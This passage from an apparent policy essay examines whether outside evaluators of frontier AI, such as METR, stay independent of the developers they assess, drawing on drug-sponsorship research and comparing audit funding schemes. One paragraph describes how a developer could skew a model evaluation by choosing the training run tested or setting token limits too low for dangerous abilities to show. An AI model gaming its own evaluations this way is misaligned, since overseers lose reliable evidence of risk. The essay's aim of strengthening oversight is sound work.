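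An organisation under the company's control would probably not have published those findings. But they are a limited test of METR's independence, because on both occasions METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. That judgement may well have been correct, but it means nobody has seen METR publish a finding that would force the company to withdraw a model. METR's other November finding, that Anthropic's progress had sped up, could even have pleased investors.

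A better test would compare how evaluators with and without ties to a developer judge the same evidence. A researcher could start with the 449 reports that Stephen Casper and colleagues collected, record who funded each one, and check whether evaluators with closer ties reached milder conclusions about similar models. This comparison would be rough because many reports examine different risks, but it would be the first measurement of the disputed effect.

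The evaluators' remaining defence is that there aren't enough experts without ties to developers. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present because the field is so undeveloped. Many people who understand frontier models learned about them at frontier developers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that these people often can't sell their shares for some time after they leave. Excluding everyone with such a history would leave assessments to people who know less about the systems. That is a good reason to hire former employees, but a checklist should still include their old jobs.

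Publishing more of the evidence would make the evaluators' ties matter less, because critics could check the reasoning even if they distrusted the evaluator. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that discussion of verification and auditing has outpaced the science. Companies rarely make safety claims clear enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

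### What sponsorship does to drug research

Medical researchers have studied the effect of sponsorship for decades. Bak-Coleman refers to a review from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. The 2017 edition, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with different sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable efficacy results, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

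Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference. The industry studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. A sponsor can get flattering results from well-run trials by testing its drug against a weak rival or at a favourable dose, or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished.

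AI developers can influence evaluations in similar ways. A developer could choose which training run an assessor examines, as OpenAI did for METR, or set a token limit too low for a dangerous ability to appear. Even an honest and skilful evaluator would then publish accurate results from a test that suited the developer. Rules about the evaluator's shares or previous jobs wouldn't prevent this.

The Cochrane figures can't be used to estimate how much sponsorship affects AI evaluations. A drug company usually pays for the trial and sells the drug, while METR takes no payment from developers and its donors are at least one step removed from those companies. On the other hand, drug researchers can often recruit patients without the manufacturer's help, but nobody can test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. The figures do show that sponsorship can shift conclusions even where methods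 are good and disclosure is routine.

Medicine's remedies may apply to AI evaluation better than its numbers do. Researchers register many clinical trials in advance and list what they will measure, so that others can notice if a result is missing. Before starting work, an embedded evaluator could likewise publish its questions and the access it has requested. Readers could then see which questions the final report left unanswered.

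### Who chooses the auditor

Several proposals would change who pays evaluators, who selects them, or both.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements, as now | Donors or the developer | The developer | Hope of another invitation |
| AI Assessment Fund | Developers, into a common pool | The fund | Contributors leave or gain control of the fund |
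| Audits required by law | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The developer looks for a lenient auditor |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Political pressure, or developers that stay out |
| Compulsory levy | Every developer the law covers | A public body | Lobbying over the rate and the rules |
| Public evaluators | Taxpayers | The government | Politics, and staff who hope to work for developers |

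Koivula and Tlaie proposed the AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Each leading company would contribute a small share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as 0.05%. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

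The sums are modest. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $22 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, and 0.05% of that is $11 million. At the $300,000 per researcher assumed earlier for FAR.AI, $11 million would pay for about 37 people, slightly more than METR employs.

The fund would stop companies from directly paying the people who assess them. It would be less effective against interests that all the companies share, such as keeping assessments short or avoiding any test that could delay a release. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, should bring the founders together and provide the first money. They cite the AI Safety Fund's outside administrator as a precedent, but the Forum took over that fund when the administrator closed. The new fund would need rules for replacing a failed administrator that bar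 the developers and their association from taking over. Companies could also stop contributing or refuse to admit an assessor the fund had selected.

A legal requirement addresses the problem of developers refusing audits. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys proposals from other states, Congress and the industry. Required annual audits would also give auditors steadier income than grants do, and a reason to hire and train people before 2028.

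But a company that is required to get an audit can still choose its auditor. If developers in Illinois hire their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits, those auditors will have the same reason to avoid upsetting their clients that Arthur Andersen had with Enron. The risk may grow because developers that must buy an audit every year will want a quick, cheap one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a clean audit from a weak auditor could help a developer defend itself in court.

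Rules on who qualifies as an auditor would limit this while still letting developers choose their auditor. The EU AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators of the most powerful models should have, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Strict rules would exclude unqualified firms, but a developer could still pick the most lenient qualified one. If the rules were too strict, only large consultancies might qualify, and they are the firms most likely to have other business with developers.

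In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. Auditors would have less reason to please a particular developer because the clearinghouse would assign their next audit.

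Because participation is optional, a developer with something to hide could stay out unless customers or regulators insisted on an audit. A compulsory levy would fix that. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to oversee financial auditors and funded it through compulsory fees on listed companies. A similar charge on large AI developers could pay for their audits, and a public body could choose the auditors. Developers would still lobby over the rate and the rules, but they couldn't drop an auditor for writing a harsh report.

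Any public body that assigned the auditors would be exposed to political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of US federal agencies, which is partly why they prefer private auditors under government oversight to direct testing by an agency. But a president who could pressure an agency could probably also pressure a clearinghouse that the government oversees. Giving the clearinghouse's leaders fixed terms and choosing randomly among qualified auditors would make favouritism harder to arrange and easier to notice.

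Developers do not pay for testing by public evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute. But a government may not welcome a damaging report about a company whose AI investment it wants, and institute staff may hope for a much better-paid job at a developer they are testing. An institute also needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model unless the law gives it a right of access. Governments would therefore need rules on past employers and job offers, which AEF-1 lacks, and a power to test models without the developer's consent, which no private evaluator has.
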